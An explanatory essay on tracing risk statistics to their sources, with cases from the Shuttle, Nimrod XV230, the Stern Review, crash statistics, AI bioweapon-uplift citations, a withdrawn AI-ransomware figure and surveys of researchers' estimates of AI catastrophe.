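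By early 1986 the Shuttle had flown too few times to test an estimate of 1 in 100,000. It had completed 24 flights without a loss, which by the rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the loss rate at 1 in 8. By its retirement in 2011 it had flown 135 times, and NASA had lost two vehicles, *Challenger* and *Columbia*. That is about 1 loss in 68 flights, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19. If the true rate had been 1 in 100,000, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million.

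The record is less decisive about the rival booster figures, because only *Challenger* was lost to a booster. At the panel's rate of 1 in 1,000 per booster, the chance of at least one such loss in 135 flights was about 24%. At 1 in 50 per booster, NASA would have expected five or six losses, and the chance of no more than one was about 3%. The raw historical rate was therefore probably too high for the Shuttle, although the comparison isn't quite fair because NASA redesigned the joints after the accident.

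Calculating the risk instead of using a target helped less than one might expect. In *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, Williams, Ross and Nieberding report that formal risk studies from about a dozen years after the first launch gave failure probabilities many times lower than the one calculated once the programme had ended. Williams and colleagues attribute much of this optimism to the studies' focus on hardware, which left out the human errors behind most launch failures.

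### Nimrod XV230 and a "tolerable" fire risk

A risk rating in words, like a number, can start as an assumption and later be cited as a finding. On 2 September 2006, the Royal Air Force patrol aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the background for the British government and concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had most probably reached a very hot duct carrying air from the engines.

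The fleet already had a safety case that listed a fire at this duct as hazard H73. BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, had done the first two phases of the safety case, and a Ministry of Defence project team did the third, with the technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. When BAE Systems handed over its part in 2004, it had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". H73 was among them, so nobody had properly assessed it by then. According to the review, BAE Systems gave its customer the misleading impression that the task was complete.

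The project team later rated H73 "Tolerable". Haddon-Cave found that the team had dealt with the outstanding risks on a "manifestly inadequate, flawed and unrealistic basis" and that this hazard was plainly not tolerable. A widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years, underlay the whole exercise. That record provides little evidence about the risk of a rare fire, for the same reason that 24 Shuttle flights provided little evidence about the risk of booster failure. There had also been a recent warning in November 2004, when a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227.

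The project team and QinetiQ could both have caught the error by reading BAE Systems' reports. The review found that the project team had not read them carefully or otherwise checked the work before signing it off. QinetiQ supported the sign-off without having read the reports. Anyone who later saw "Tolerable" beside H73, with an independent adviser's support, would reasonably have taken it for the result of an assessment.

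Rae and colleagues note that assessors sometimes record only their activities in the report and deliver the conclusions separately, for example as slides, a practice that Haddon-Cave criticised. A reader can guard against this by looking up the hazard in the underlying log and checking whether its status changed and, if so, what new evidence had arrived. The entry for H73, for example, went from "Unclassified" to "Tolerable" without a proper analysis.

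### The Stern Review's 0.1% a year

The economist Nicholas Stern led the *Stern Review*, a British government review of the economics of climate change published in 2006. The *Stern Review* had to compare the cost of cutting emissions now with benefits many decades later, so it had to decide how much weight to give to future people's wellbeing. Stern rejected the idea that people matter less because they are born later. The remaining reason for giving them less weight was that a catastrophe might wipe out humanity before they were born.

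The model therefore needed an annual chance of extinction, and Stern set it at 0.1%. The weight on wellbeing *t* years ahead is then:

weight = e^(−0.001 × *t*)

After 100 years the weight is 0.905, so people living then count almost as much as people today. With an annual rate of 1.5%, the weight would be 0.22, and the case for expensive early action would look much weaker. For Stern's purpose, it mattered mostly that the rate was low. Whether the true chance of extinction was 0.1% or 0.01% would have made little difference to the weight.

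For a forecast of extinction, the same difference is a factor of ten. At 0.1% a year, the chance of extinction within a century is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 0.095, or 9.5%

The Stern Review itself remarked that an almost 10% chance of extinction per century seemed high, and that humanity's survival for so long would be remarkable at that rate. At 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving even 10,000 years is about 1 in 22,000. The rate could still be right for the present, since nuclear weapons and other man-made dangers are recent, but Stern had not estimated those dangers.

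Ten years later, *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, a report by the Global Challenges Foundation and the Global Priorities Project, cited the *Stern Review*'s 0.1% annual chance of extinction as an estimate. It compared this figure with the risk from road accidents and concluded that a typical person was more than five times as likely to die in an extinction event as in a car crash.

The arithmetic is easy to reconstruct. Road accidents killed about 1.25 million people a year out of a world population of some 7.3 billion, or 0.017%. Dividing the 0.1% extinction rate by 0.017% gives about six. The extinction rate is a placeholder, unlike the count of road deaths, but readers can't tell this from the ratio, and the comparison with a familiar risk like car crashes makes both numbers sound like statistics.

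*The Atlantic* reported the comparison in April 2016 and applied it to the average American. Roughly 1 in 9,500 Americans died on the roads each year, so the ratio for them would be over nine. "More than five times" was still true, but it was no longer the right figure for the population described. After the Global Priorities Project sent a correction, the magazine changed the article and explained that it had presented an economic modelling assumption as a vetted scholarly estimate.

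The correction changed what readers could say about the source, but the chance of extinction remained as uncertain as before. The *Stern Review* isn't evidence that the risk is 9.5% per century, though someone may have other good reasons to believe that figure or a far higher one. Surveys on AI catastrophe collect such judgements directly from specialists.

### When nobody can find the basis

Some citation trails end in a missing report, a personal communication or an unreferenced sentence. The reader should then treat the figure as a placeholder, whatever later documents call it, and look for independent evidence that bounds it, as the range safety officer did by counting rockets.

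Very small probabilities are harder, because no count can limit them closely enough. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from the fact that a report gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the condition that its own argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

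P(X|A) is the figure in the report. P(not A) is the chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and P(X|not A) is the chance of catastrophe if it does.

Suppose a report states a probability of 10⁻⁹, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also 1 in 1,000:

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The result is a thousand times the stated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the report had stated 10⁻⁴⁰, the result would still be 10⁻⁶. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports a real case in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, although physicists had published no such number.

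The formula hardly changes larger probabilities. With the same two inputs, a stated 10% becomes 9.99%. The formula is therefore useful for figures like one in a billion and unnecessary for most equipment failure rates.

Error rates in medicine give some evidence of how often arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite a study of medical papers which estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They treat this as a minimum for the share of papers that are flawed, because many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff also miscalculate roughly 1% to 2% of drug doses, even though a mistake may kill the patient. Neither rate comes from risk assessments, but both suggest that a one-in-a-billion chance of error is far too low.

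An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age failed because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test knew the relevant theory, but their model left out a reaction of lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. A reader can estimate the chance that each of the three parts is adequate, then multiply those chances. If they are 99.9%, 99% and 99%, the argument has a 2.1% chance of failing.

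The safety report for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, relied on an analysis that put the risk of creating a dangerous form of matter below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. The analysis took about 30 steps, so an error rate of only 1 in 10,000 per step would give it a 0.3% chance of being wrong. It was in fact flawed, because it relied partly on the fact that the Earth and other bodies had survived natural particle collisions, and nobody could have observed a universe in which the Earth had not survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, after the accelerator had run for five years. Their corrected analysis put the risk below 10⁻¹² per year, so the original conclusion still held.

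### Are the other two inputs guesses?

An obvious objection is that the formula replaces one unsupported number with two. The result depends heavily on them, as a few choices for the same stated 10⁻⁹ make clear:

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Chance of catastrophe if it is | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
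| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ |

The results differ by a factor of about 9,000, so someone who wants to stop or approve a project can pick a row that supports their position. Ord and colleagues concede that accurate values are very unlikely to be available, and that the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed is usually the harder of the two to judge.

They reply that crude values are still enough to change how one reads the report. Taking the 10⁻⁹ at face value is also a guess, because it assumes that the chance of a flaw, or the danger if there is one, is practically zero. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends rough inputs more generally, with *Challenger* as its example. The engineers who opposed that launch had no large statistical trials either, and decision-makers often have to rely on imprecise and contested expert judgements because doing nothing is also a choice.

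The reply gives a convincing reason to distrust the 10⁻⁹ but a much weaker reason to believe the 10⁻⁶. Ord and colleagues' treatment of the Large Hadron Collider suggests that the formula is better used to work backwards from the decision. For illustration, they set a limit of 1,000 expected deaths for a disaster that would kill 6.5 billion people, so the probability of disaster must stay below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. Nobody has to invent that limit, but anyone who considers the project safe enough should be able to explain why the chance falls below it.

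An assessment can guard against a mistaken assumption by adding a second, independent argument. The 2008 safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider argued that any black holes would evaporate. If they did not, they would probably be unable to lose their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced similar ones that stopped inside the Earth without destroying it. If they could lose their charge, any able to destroy the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Each argument covers part of the risk that remains if the previous one fails, provided that they do not all depend on the same mistake.

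Ord and colleagues argue that the formula wouldn't forbid everything, though some readers worry it would because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Without a plausible mechanism, they say, *not* dropping the pencil seems equally likely to end it, so the two possibilities cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own method. If there is a 90% chance that the method is wrong and the report's estimate of 10⁻⁹ should stand, the combined estimate is still about 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the original.

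An analyst who publishes such a revised figure should print the two guessed inputs beside it and label it as a calculation from assumptions. Otherwise, the next report may cite "one in a million" as a finding.

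## Checking figures in AI policy documents

A policy document about AI may base its argument on one memorable percentage or on a claim with no number. The checks that work on failure rates work on both. For a claim with no number, the reader compares its wording with the cited source and checks whether "might" has been changed to "will".

### Human error and 94% of crashes

For years, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), stated on its web page about automated vehicles that "94% of serious crashes are due to human error". According to Vice's *Famous Statistic Blaming Car Crashes on Human Error Is Wrong*, the page said that the technology's potential to save lives was rooted in this fact, and promoters of automated vehicles made it their main argument. A reader could easily conclude that automated vehicles would prevent nearly all crashes.

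The number comes from a survey that Congress ordered. NHTSA investigated 6,949 crashes between 2005 and 2007, and 5,470 of them form a nationally representative sample, representing about 2.19 million crashes. A crash qualified only if it happened between 6 a.m. and midnight, an ambulance crew had been dispatched, and a car or other light passenger vehicle needed towing. The police and at least one of the vehicles also had to be at the scene when the investigator arrived.

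For each crash, the investigator normally chose one "critical reason", the immediate reason for the event that led to the first impact. It is often the last failure in a longer chain. NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015), a two-page summary of the results, assigns the critical reason to the driver in 94% of crashes (±2.2 percentage points). Vehicles, the environment and unknown reasons account for about 2% each. According to the summary, the critical reason is "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash" or as a judgement of who was at fault.

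Suppose a driver with worn tyres takes a wet bend too fast, on a road whose wide lanes encourage speeding. The investigator would probably record a decision error by the driver. The tyres and the road might be listed as "associated factors", but the crash would still count towards the 94%. The survey recorded road design as the critical reason in only about 1,000 of the 2.19 million crashes. Its method gave road design little chance to be the last failure, so the low count doesn't show that road design rarely matters.

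The summary also breaks down the driver errors, as percentages of the crashes assigned to drivers. Recalculated as shares of all crashes, they are:

| Driver's error | Estimated crashes | Share of all crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition, such as distraction | 845,000 | 39% |
| Decision, such as driving too fast | 684,000 | 31% |
| Performance, such as poor steering | 210,000 | 10% |
| Non-performance, mainly sleep | 145,000 | 7% |
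| Other | 162,000 | 7% |

A computer that never looked away or fell asleep would address the recognition and non-performance errors, or about 45% of crashes. Perfect control of the vehicle would raise that to 55%. The decision errors would disappear only if designers made the vehicle drive more cautiously than people do, and the computer could make new mistakes. It might also avoid a few crashes outside the 94%, such as by slowing down on ice. This calculation is rough, but it shows that the survey does not directly measure the share of crashes that are preventable.

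The US transportation secretary, Elaine Chao, still gave 94% as the share of crashes due to human error in January 2018, according to Streetsblog, a news site on transport and street design. NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2018), published two months later, was a new edition with stronger warnings. It repeated that investigators assigned a critical reason without suggesting that it caused the crash, and it added a section on the survey's limits. The agency left the wording on its own automated vehicles page unchanged for almost four more years.

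That page also added the word "serious". The survey required a towed vehicle and an ambulance call-out, but it did not require that anyone be badly hurt.

People with no interest in automation used the figure too. Two witnesses before the Maine legislature argued against compulsory vehicle inspections and attached NHTSA's summary to their statements. One wrote that 94% of accidents "are caused by drivers". The other wrote 96%, although the summary gives 94%, and listed shares that add up to 102%. Both relied on the 2% of crashes assigned to vehicles, the weakest part of the survey for their purpose, because investigators had only looked at the vehicles from outside. NHTSA warns that the results may not represent hidden faults.

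Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, campaigned against the figure. Safety groups wrote to the transportation secretary in December 2021, and Sentinel Colorado reports that they considered the figure an "excuse" for the rise in crashes. In January 2022 Homendy told the Associated Press that the department should stop using it. The AP story, published in Transport Topics as *NTSB’s Homendy Calls DOT’s Serious Crash Stat Misleading*, describes the statistic as blaming crashes "solely" on drivers. That claim is stronger than the one in either the survey or NHTSA's web page, so the story changed the claim again.

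Within two weeks, an interviewer for Streetsblog's *'It Ain't 94 Percent'* (2022) asked Homendy why it was important for NHTSA to remove the line. Homendy answered that crash investigators also look at the vehicle, the road and the regulator's oversight. The article attributes the number to "a single 2015" study, but the newest crash in the data was 14 years old when the article appeared.

In this case, later documents nearly always repeated the survey's number correctly, but they changed its qualitative claim from "the driver's failure came last" to "the driver caused the crash", and then to an argument for a technology that the survey had not examined.

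### Biological misuse and the missing control group

The claim that AI could help people make biological weapons spread mostly without numerical estimates. In 2023 the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, published *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. It discusses whether developers should release their most capable models for anyone to run and modify, and gives biological weapons as one reason for caution.

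In *Propaganda or Science*, 1a3orn (2023), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, checked the sources the paper cites on this point. The first test was whether each source shows that a language model provides information people could not easily get elsewhere. The second was whether it shows that a lack of such information is what stops them. The second test matters because the real obstacle may be equipment, materials or practical skill.

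1a3orn sorted the citations into three groups:

| Group | What the policy paper cited | What the sources contained |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Two papers on AI systems for chemistry; a statement from a biosecurity meeting | Systems that relied on tools built by human experts; mostly references to government documents |
| Company material | OpenAI's report on its model GPT-4; a blog post and testimony from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models | Conclusions, with little or none of the evidence behind them |
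| Scientific papers | An essay on possible misuse; an experiment with students and chatbots | No experiment in the essay; no control group in the experiment |

In the experiment, students without graduate training in science asked several chatbots how somebody might cause a pandemic. The chatbots gave relevant answers. But no group of students tried the same task with a search engine alone, so the experiment could not show whether the chatbots had made it easier.

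Without a control group, the result doesn't show how much the chatbot helped. Suppose 60 of 100 people succeed with a chatbot. The chatbot has raised the success rate by less than a tenth if 55 of another 100 people succeed with a search engine, but has quadrupled it if only 15 do.

The policy paper cited this experiment twice. It also cited the essay and the meeting's statement, which both cite the experiment, so these apparently separate sources partly rely on the same evidence. An overview by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, cited the same experiment for the claim that AIs "will increase the number of people who could commit acts of bioterrorism".

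The policy paper omitted the essay's reservations. The essay left open how much better language models were than search engines and called the risks "still largely speculative", but the paper cited it to support the claim that capable models could make it easier for non-experts to obtain known biological weapons. The paper also credited GPT-4 with re-engineering "known harmful biochemical compounds", while the OpenAI passage that 1a3orn found referred only to some compounds that were publicly available online.

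Anthropic's material was the strongest evidence in the collection and the hardest to check. Biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours testing the company's models. Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could speed up misuse compared with internet access alone. It judged the effect small at the time but thought it could become a real danger within two to three years. Anthropic's blog post does not give the data, the size of the effect or how the experts made the comparison. The policy paper also cited a newspaper report of congressional testimony by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, but that report describes the same research, so the two citations share one origin. 1a3orn accepted that Anthropic's material was "more than zero evidence" but thought it too little to base a law on.

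### Replies to the audit

One reply came from an author of a second study by the same research group. In that study, people with some training in biology questioned two versions of an open model, again without a control group. The author agreed that a search-engine control would have made the study much more rigorous, and said the team had considered one beforehand and decided against it. The author also agreed that the study did not show that current open models significantly increased the risk from non-experts. These concessions were about the second study, while the policy paper's citations led to an earlier experiment, which also lacked a control group.

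The author maintained that future models would still increase the danger. A capable model can explain difficult material and answer follow-up questions like a tutor, which a search engine cannot do. The author asked doubters whether they would also bet that language models would have no effect on drug research in the next three to ten years. If not, they would have to explain why weapons research was different. This argument is reasonable, but it is a forecast that the experiments had not tested.

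Other readers objected that 1a3orn had misdescribed the policy paper. The audit opens by saying that the paper argues for a ban on powerful open models, but the paper recommends that developers assess a model's risks and keep it closed if they outweigh the benefits. In a footnote, the paper adds that it does not claim existing models are too risky and makes no prediction about the next generation. 1a3orn conceded paying too little attention to the difference between current and future models, but replied that the paper described dangers from the distant future while recommending policies for the near future.

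Another weakness of the audit is that 1a3orn treated the paper as a fair sample of the evidence because several AI policy specialists had praised it. Commenters pointed out that those specialists had co-written it, so their praise was not independent evidence of its quality. 1a3orn would have caught this by applying the audit's own method to the praise.

1a3orn also found that Open Philanthropy had funded most of the organisations in the citation chain, and suggested that the funder might have got the conclusions it wanted. A shared funder is a reason to look for shared assumptions, but is weaker evidence of dependence than shared data. An employee of another organisation funded by Open Philanthropy replied that in their year and a half there, the funder had almost never asked for work on a specific topic. Another commenter noted that Open Philanthropy had also funded the institute behind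 an opposing paper, which argued that knowledge is not the main obstacle to making such weapons.

The audit therefore showed that the citations did not support the claim about current models, though the claim could still be true. One paper's references are weak evidence about the rest of the field.

### What later uplift studies found

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), an uplift study, includes the comparison that the 2023 experiments lacked. Researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with either the internet alone or both the internet and AI models. The main sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2% of those with AI (about four people) and 6.6% of those without (about five).

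The researchers also combined the results of the separate tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible both with no benefit and with AI more than doubling the chance of success. It tested models from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have come out since.

Exercises on paper have produced larger effects. In 2025, Anthropic stated in its own risk report that people using its model Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high on a planning task as people with only the internet. Planning is easier than laboratory work, so both results can be right.

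In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked 46 specialists and 22 experienced forecasters about human-caused epidemics. The median specialist put the annual chance of one that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Both figures are expert judgements, so a later report that cited the 1.5% as a measured effect of AI would repeat the mistake made with the Stern Review's extinction rate.

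Policy documents have been slower to change their sources. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written for the state's governor and published in June 2025, drew on OpenAI's and Anthropic's own assessments to argue that biological risks had grown. It came out before the laboratory trial had results, so anyone using it today should also look up the trial.

The evidence that AI can help with some of the steps is much stronger than it was in 2023. The best test so far of the stronger claim, that AI enables novices to do the laboratory work, did not support it but was too small to rule it out.

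### Ransomware and the 80% figure

In ransomware attacks, criminals lock or steal an organisation's data and demand payment. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a working paper by Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues dated April 2025, stated that 80.83% of recorded ransomware events in 2024 were the work of "threat actors utilizing AI". Two of the four authors belonged to a cybersecurity group at the MIT Sloan School of Management, and the other two worked for Safe Security, a company that sells AI-based tools for managing cyber risk.

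The paper's tables show that the 80.83% figure comes from labelling certain criminal groups as users of AI and counting every attack by those groups, whether or not anyone used AI in it. Eight groups with this label carried out 2,272 of the 2,811 attacks. If each of them had used AI in one attack out of ten, the share of attacks with AI would have been about 8%.

The total of 2,811 also has a problem. It is presented as the number of recorded ransomware events, but it exactly matches the sum of the 2024 attacks by the ten groups in a later table. The percentage based on it therefore seems to be the share of those attacks carried out by eight of the ten groups, and it leaves out attacks by all other groups.

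Play and Medusa account for the remaining 539 attacks. The heading of the later table labels all ten groups "AI associated", which would make the share 100%, but neither Play nor Medusa is on the paper's list of 29 actors that use AI. Elsewhere, Siegel and colleagues write that the ten groups account for almost 80% of all ransomware attacks, which is a different claim with nearly the same number. A reader could have found these contradictions with simple arithmetic and no knowledge of cybercrime.

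The MIT-linked paper gave little evidence for its "AI-enabled" labels. *Security Community Slams MIT-Linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* (Gooding, 2025) criticizes it mainly for providing neither a dataset nor a definition of the term. The paper cites advisories from the US cybersecurity agency CISA for several groups, but none of those advisories mention AI. It also presents WannaCry and NotPetya, two outbreaks from 2017, as examples of AI-powered attacks.

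The wording became stronger before the figure had left the paper. In the text, AI-using groups carried out 80.83% of the attacks. In the executive summary, AI "drives 80% of the ransomware attacks". Other publications then repeated the stronger version:

- Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *Newsletter #59* (2025) told readers that 80% of ransomware attacks "are now powered by AI".
- Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, changed 2,272 attacks to "more than 2,272" and assured readers that the statistic "isn't theoretical".
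- Rosenquist (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Used in 80% of Ransomware Attacks*, turned a share of attacks by certain groups into how often attackers use AI.
- A technology news site ran the headline TechRadar's *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI*, which implies that somebody had examined the other fifth and found no AI.

All of these go back to one calculation.

At the end of October 2025, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont called the paper "absolutely ridiculous". He said it claimed without evidence that almost every major ransomware group used AI, and that this was untrue of many groups he monitored. Marcus Hutchins, another well-known researcher, mocked its method. MIT Sloan then took the paper down and posted a note saying it was being updated after recent reviews, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025).

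Michael Siegel, the paper's first author, replied that its main points were that criminals were using more AI, that somebody should find a way to measure this, and that companies could prepare. Those points may be right, but if somebody still needs to find a way to measure criminals' use of AI, the paper is a poor source for a measurement of it to two decimal places.

The business school also corrected its own article about the research. It gave the article a more neutral title, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*. The rewritten version, Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, carries an editor's note about the removed references. In May 2026 the note still described the working paper as "being updated".

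The critics had better evidence for 2025 than the paper did. Gooding compares the paper with that year's reports from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, and the telecoms company Verizon. Both reports described criminals using AI for things like phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords. Neither found that AI was behind ransomware on anything like the claimed scale. But some critics claimed more than their evidence could support for long. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes Beaumont as writing that generative AI ransomware "is not a thing".

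By July 2026, there was evidence that criminals can run ransomware attacks with AI. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports findings by the security company Sysdig on an attack known as JadePuffer, in which one hacker used AI agents to automate most of the work. The agents wrote code to break in, stole data and negotiated with the victim. This attack doesn't support the 80% figure, which was for 2024 and would need a count of attacks from that year.

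Better counts may come from AI developers, who can see what some attackers do with their models. Anthropic (2026) analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and shared some of the results with Verizon for its 2026 report. The data cover only accounts that one company caught, so they cannot be used to estimate what share of all attacks involved AI.

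In the ransomware case, a number and a qualitative claim spread together. The claim has since gained some support, but the number no longer has any.

### Speed, advocacy and hidden evidence

These figures spread much faster than the engineering ones. The Dutch tank frequency took 18 years to get from a study of six sites to the national guideline of 1999, and analysts still use it. Less than seven months after a working paper published the ransomware percentage, newsletters and news sites had repeated it and the paper had been withdrawn. Engineers usually look up a failure rate because they need it for a calculation, whereas people pass on a striking percentage about AI because it is news, even if they will never calculate anything with it.

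Correction can also be quick if the critics are well known and the publisher cares about its reputation, though NHTSA left its own pages uncorrected for several years. Even after a correction, nobody is responsible for correcting the copies. MIT Sloan could change only its own pages, whereas a regulator that changes a prescribed failure frequency changes it for every analyst in the country.

Engineering figures can also involve interested parties, as NASA's booster estimate showed, but the AI cases involve more of them, with conflicting interests. The 94% figure helped both people who wanted automated vehicles and people who wanted to abolish vehicle inspections. Safe Security had a product to sell, and so does the security company Socket, which published Gooding's criticism. 1a3orn opposed restrictions on open models, and the second biology study recommended that developers carry insurance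 against catastrophes. These interests don't make anyone wrong, but a reader should trace critics' claims too, since the claim about a ban on open models doesn't hold up when traced.

The hardest difference to deal with is that outsiders cannot see some of the evidence. Anyone can recalculate a pipe-break rate from published failures and reactor-years, but a company's tests of biological misuse may contain details that would be dangerous to publish, and its user records are private. Some of the researchers who replied to 1a3orn gave the danger of publishing as their reason for not making their case in full.

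A developer has reason to withhold the dangerous content of a test, but it can still publish how many people took part, how it assigned them to groups, what the comparison group was allowed to use and how each group scored, without revealing the answers. If a document reports only the conclusion, the reader should record it as the developer's judgement and count it as one source, however many policy papers cite it.

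## Checking survey estimates of AI catastrophe

In the spring of 2023, articles in the *New York Times* and *Time* reported that half of those working on AI saw at least a 10% chance of it destroying humanity. The figure has to be an expert judgement because such an event has never happened. But it comes from a survey whose questionnaire and data are public, so anyone can check which question the respondents were answering.

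### The survey behind "half of AI researchers"

The original source is the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* by AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley. AI Impacts emailed about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences. It received 738 responses, some partial, for a response rate of 17%.

In one question, all participants were asked to assume that machines would eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Of the 559 people who answered, 48% gave the worst outcome a probability of at least 10%, and 25% gave it zero.

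Two smaller, randomly chosen groups also answered a question about extinction. One group of 149 estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The other, of 162, estimated the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause the same outcome.

"Half" could therefore refer to the 48% of 559 people or to the group of 162. Sundin reports in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* that 81 people in that group answered 10% or more. Even if the 162 were a random sample of AI researchers, the 95% confidence interval would run from 42% to 58%. Neither question was about extinction alone.

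### How the wording changes the result

AI Impacts repeated the survey in October 2023 and added four publication venues. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 2,778 people took part, 15% of those contacted. The table compares the two years.

| What respondents gave a probability for | Year | Answers | Median | Share at 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
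| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 48% |
| | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 2022 | 149 | 5% | not reported |
| | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, from inability to control AI | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 50% |
| | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same, from AI advances within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so the risk from losing control cannot be greater than the risk from AI advances overall. Yet the median estimate for loss of control was twice as high in both years. Different people answered the two questions, and AI Impacts suggests the difference was due to chance or to a common bias that makes a specific story seem more likely than a general one.

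The two groups were closer in 2023 than their medians suggest. Their shares were 47% and 51%, a gap small enough to be chance. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% as soon as slightly more than half of a group answers 10% or more. Two writers could therefore report medians of 5% and 10% for groups whose answers were almost the same.

The 2023 paper is also inconsistent about the threshold. Its abstract gives the share of respondents who answered "at least" 10%, while a later passage describes the same results as "greater than" 10%. For the question about control, "at least" must be right, because the median answer was exactly 10% and would have been higher if 51% of the group had answered more than 10%. IFLScience, a science news site, copied the "greater than" version from the paper.

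For the question put to all respondents, the mean fell from 14% to 9% between the two surveys, while the median stayed at 5%. A writer who still cites the 48% figure is using a result that the same organisation has since replaced with 38%.

The newer paper's publication date can also mislead readers. The paper appeared in a journal in October 2025, but its respondents answered in October 2023, so citing it as a 2025 study makes their opinions look two years newer than they are.

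### What later writers kept and dropped

Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) gave the figure its best-known form in *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, where they asked readers to imagine boarding an aeroplane after half its engineers had warned of a 10% chance that it would crash. Harris and Raskin had founded the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit whose website said that half of AI researchers believed in a 10% or greater chance that humans would "go extinct from their inability to control AI". A month after their article, the physicist Max Tegmark compared AI to an approaching asteroid in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (2023) and linked to the survey as the source.

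Harris also used the statistic in a talk with Raskin. BroBible's *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers* quoted it in full, but the headline left out the 10% and reported only that half of researchers believed AI "could" cause extinction. Half is probably too low if the headline is taken literally, since three-quarters of the 2022 respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a nonzero chance.

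Some writers stayed much closer to the survey. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a web page that accompanies a book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, reported that 48% "of respondents" gave at least 10% to an outcome that was "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", though a more frightening number would obviously have helped the book's argument. Coverage of the 2023 survey was similarly mixed. The Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024) included the threshold, but the news site Semafor omitted it.

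| Source | What it kept | What it changed or dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Harari and colleagues | 10% or more; disempowerment | 162 answers became "over 700"; conference authors became researchers "behind the leading" AI companies |
| Center for Humane Technology | 10% or more; inability to control AI | Disempowerment; respondents became AI researchers in general |
| Tegmark | 10% or more | Disempowerment; respondents became AI researchers in general |
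| BroBible (headline) | "Half" | The 10%; disempowerment |
| *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* | 48% of respondents; the wording of the question | Authors became "attendees"; 559 answers became 738 |
| Washington Examiner | A majority of respondents; 5% or more | Human-level machines became "superintelligence" |
| Semafor | A majority of researchers surveyed | "At least 5%" became "a 5% chance" |
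| IFLScience | The range of results across wordings | The 5% median became a "mean" |

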